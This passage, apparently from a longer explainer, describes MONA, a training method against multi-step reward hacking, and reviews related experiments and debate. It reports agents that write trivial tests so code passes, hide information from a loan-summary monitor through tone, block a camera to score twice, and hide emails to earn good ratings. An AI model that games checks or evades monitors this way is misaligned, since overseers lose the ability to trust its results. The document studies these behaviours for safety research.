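4. Training makes the action more or less likely according to the immediate reward plus the approval. Rewards from later steps don't count towards it.

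Ordinary reinforcement learning does count later rewards. If r_i is the reward for step i, it looks for the action that maximizes

r_i + expected value of (γ r_(i+1) + γ² r_(i+2) + … )

Here γ is a number up to 1 that can give distant rewards less weight. MONA replaces everything after the first term with the rater's approval:

immediate reward_i + approval_i

The researchers split each recorded run into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and apply a standard learning algorithm to the steps.

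The invented numbers below show how this can change what an assistant learns. Both methods receive the same rewards, and γ is 1.

| First action | Reward for this step, including approval | Expected later reward | Total in ordinary training | Total in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask which booking to cancel | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Hide the airline's emails | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Ordinary training favours hiding the emails because the user never finds out about a failed refund and so always gives a good rating. MONA favours asking as long as the rater sees no reason why the filter would help, even if the rater doesn't recognize it as part of a trick.

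The main difference between MONA and fixing bad behaviour after someone notices it is that MONA does not require a person or a monitoring program to detect the behaviour first. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that tries to make money by sending malicious software, while a program scans its outgoing code. Penalizing the agent whenever the scanner finds something might teach it to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn no reward unless a rater thought it was useful.

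### What the agents learned

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks, giving both the same supervision. Two of the tasks used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had only two steps each.

In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The code earned a reward for the share of tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

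Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order. Its code could then pass by returning the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list.

Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more reward, but MONA's code did better on separate high-quality tests. Farquhar and colleagues plot these results as curves but don't give final scores. They had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already too good at these problems to show much improvement. They believe this instruction affected what the model tried during training, so the experiment is better evidence that the trick can emerge than of how often it would.

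In the second task, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from its summary alone. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality in the summary. The researchers had built the data so that an applicant's income and expenses predicted the right answer 70% of the time, while nationality predicted it every time. Each right answer earned 1 and each wrong one cost 1, so the best score without using nationality was

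0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

MONA's model scored about 0.4. The ordinarily trained model scored well above that, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalize in either model's summaries. The ordinary model had learned to describe Welsh applicants, whom the data favoured, more positively than English ones. For example, one applicant earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. When she was Welsh, her summary described her debts as very low compared with her income, but when she was English it included a warning that she had very little money left over. Switching nationalities while keeping the right answers the same greatly lowered the ordinary model's score and left MONA's unchanged.

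The monitor mattered little. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still encoded the information in its tone. They think the model tended to avoid the subject even before training. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to pass hidden information from one step to the next, but gives weaker evidence that the monitor caused this.

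The third task, Camera Dropbox, had more steps. An agent in a grid of 16 squares earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for each move. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, and the researchers wanted the agent to push in only one box. But the agent could block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes in.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated how often each strategy appeared in data Farquhar and colleagues had released. He also trained his own agents with a less reliable source of approval.

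| | Ordinary training | MONA | Heath's best run with learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and scored twice | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pushed in one box, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

MONA's approval in this task came from a program that had already computed the intended behaviour and how much each move helped. Few real tasks have such a rater. Heath replaced it with two simple models, one predicting the chance of the intended behaviour and the other the chance of cheating, and calculated the approval as the first prediction minus the second.

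Heath's agents didn't cheat, but they rarely finished the task. The best one had an average true score of −0.363, not far above the −0.5 an agent would get for using all 50 moves without pushing in a box. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Heath acknowledges that an agent this poor may have had little opportunity to cheat, so his results don't show whether learned approval would stay safe with enough training to make the agent competent. The original percentages came from the released data, so his results don't independently confirm them either.

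Farquhar and colleagues also made the approval less reliable by adding random errors to it. Agents then had to consider more future steps to do the task well, but this also made cheating more likely. Even with large errors, the agent mostly did what the researchers wanted when the number of steps was within a certain range. In another test, they started with an agent that always cheated, and training it with MONA made it stop. This suggests that MONA does more than keep agents from discovering how to cheat.

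### How much of the result a rater may use

MONA depends on keeping results out of the approval. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by having a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary and using the result of that decision as the approval. The trained model's summaries were no longer rewarded according to its own later decisions. It still learned to signal nationality through its tone, because the copy responded to the tone and made more profitable decisions.

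They list six ways to produce an approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| What the rater does | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help if the rater had to finish the task | Rejects good steps that only the agent could follow up |
| Predicts whether the action would help if the agent carried on | Gives no credit for benefits that the rater can't foresee |
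| Asks a better predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | The predictor may forecast a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a trick |
| Finishes the task, in a simulation or for real, and uses the result | The agent may steer the rater into completing a trick |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulation and uses the result | Rewards tricks that work in the simulation |
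| Has the agent finish the task for real and uses the result | Is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second option to be the right one in many cases, since judging a step is easier than completing the whole task. The ordering of the options by safety is supported mostly by argument. Their loan experiment tested one of the outcome-based options, and Heath's small study could not show whether safety declines steadily along that order.

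Liang and colleagues, by contrast, found that seeing outcomes improved ratings. Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight can reduce flattery, which takes only one step, but argue that it rewards longer schemes. The two findings are compatible because hindsight is most useful for facts that the agent can't influence, such as a manufacturer's specifications. A rater who sees the outcome can tell that a chatbot lied about a television's features, but may not learn what an agent did if the agent can change what the rater will see.

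Raters can also use the results of past actions to decide what to approve. A rater who knows that cancelling an outward flight often cancels the return flight can object before the assistant makes that mistake. But a rater who studies only which actions earned high rewards may learn to approve tricks that earned them, just as a prediction market might.

### What foresight costs

Under MONA, a good action gets little reward if the rater doesn't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. A rater judging the move at the time would probably have given it a low rating, so training would not have reinforced it. Ordinary training suits Go because the rules define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is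 a good move. When the reward is only a rough measure of what people want, a strange action that scores well may be brilliant or may just exploit a flaw in the measure.

Under MONA, the agent can do more than copy the rater. It can compare many actions, including ones an expert wouldn't have thought of, and choose the one that leaves the expert best placed to continue. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly predicts how well an expert would do from each new situation, the best action under MONA leads to results at least as good as the expert's. They also prove that MONA would find the best possible behaviour if the approval were perfect. Both proofs assume accurate predictions, but studies in which people carried out research ideas found that experts often can't foresee which ones will work.

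Developers also have to decide how much counts as one step. If an assistant's single action is a program that hides the emails, cancels a booking and reports success, the whole scheme is one step and MONA can't separate its parts. Smaller steps help, but a rater then has to judge more of them and may find it hard to see the purpose of each. Developers can credit each action with the rewards from a few later steps, which usually makes the agent more capable and gives it more room to learn schemes.

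Because of the lost performance, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct it before it did serious harm, and should improve their monitoring first. They suggested exceptions where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor. METR's 2026 tests are partly consistent with this view, since GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often but fairly visibly. METR worried that a later model might learn to hide its cheating, which is the situation MONA is meant for.

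### Whether agents should aim for good evaluations

Some AI safety researchers object to any agent that aims to get high evaluations for its plans. Suppose people want an agent to make diamonds, and they build it to choose the plan that a clever person would expect to produce the most diamonds. The agent then aims for a high estimate, and making diamonds is only one way to get it. A plan with a misleading description could get an equally high estimate.

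A powerful search makes this worse. Suppose an agent considers a million plans and the person badly overrates ten of them. If any of those ten is rated above the best plan the person judged correctly, the agent will choose an overrated plan, even though the person judged 99.999% of the plans correctly. The critics would rather train an agent to value diamonds themselves. Such an agent would have a reason to correct mistakes in its own estimates, because a mistake would leave it with fewer diamonds.

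Defenders of evaluation reply that the outcome matters more than what the agent cares about, and that good evaluations lead to good outcomes. In their view, an evaluator can make mistakes as long as the agent can't find and exploit them. They also argue that teaching an agent to value diamonds depends on good evaluations too, because someone has to reward the right behaviour during training. If a plan that produced convincing pictures of diamonds is mistakenly rewarded, the agent may learn to value the pictures.

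The critics answer that their approach has fewer ways to fail. An agent that aims for good evaluations has to learn that aim, and its evaluator has to remain reliable while the agent searches for the evaluator's mistakes. An agent that values diamonds only has to learn the right value, and may not have to learn it perfectly. Defenders think both difficulties arise because people struggle to judge an AI system's plans accurately.

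The defenders argue persuasively that either approach can go wrong in training if people reward the wrong behaviour, but they are less persuasive about what happens after training. An agent that searches for highly rated plans keeps testing the evaluator for as long as people use the agent, while an agent with roughly the right values has no reason to look for the evaluator's mistakes. But nobody has shown how to give an agent those values reliably, so the argument doesn't settle which approach is safer to build.

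Part of the answer may depend on whose evaluation the agent uses and when that evaluation is made. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026) builds on a 2018 discussion by the AI researcher Abram Demski. If an agent tries to maximize a person's future evaluation, brainwashing the person can be a good plan. If it uses the person's present evaluation of the plan, brainwashing should score badly, because the person doesn't want it to happen. Byrnes compares this to someone who is proud of being honest and admires a friend who values honesty. Tricking the friend into thinking well of them might work, but imagining how the friend would react to the trick puts them off.

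Byrnes describes two unsolved problems with building such an agent. A person can't inspect the billions of plans an AI system might consider, so the agent would need a learned imitation of the person, which could diverge from the person's real judgments. The person also can't evaluate ideas they don't understand, such as a plan for a new kind of nanotechnology.

MONA addresses the part of the objection about future evaluations. Farquhar and colleagues use a diagram of which events can affect which rewards to show that ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to influence all its later rewards, and that MONA removes this incentive. An assistant trained with MONA therefore gets no extra reward for hiding emails today to improve next week's rating.

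The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive. If it describes a bad cancellation persuasively enough, the rater may approve it. Farquhar and colleagues say that raters can ask the agent to explain an action first, but this makes such persuasion more likely. They leave the problem to other methods, arguing that a trick within one step is usually easier to detect than one spread over several. That is plausible for small steps, but raters of how-to instructions and research plans scored single outputs higher when they were longer, so even one-step tricks can require specific countermeasures.

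MONA also doesn't determine the trained agent's goals, which were the critics' main concern. It stops reinforcement learning from rewarding multi-step schemes, but a language model may have picked up goals or habits elsewhere in its training. Farquhar and colleagues accept that such a model could still carry out a scheme that MONA never rewarded.
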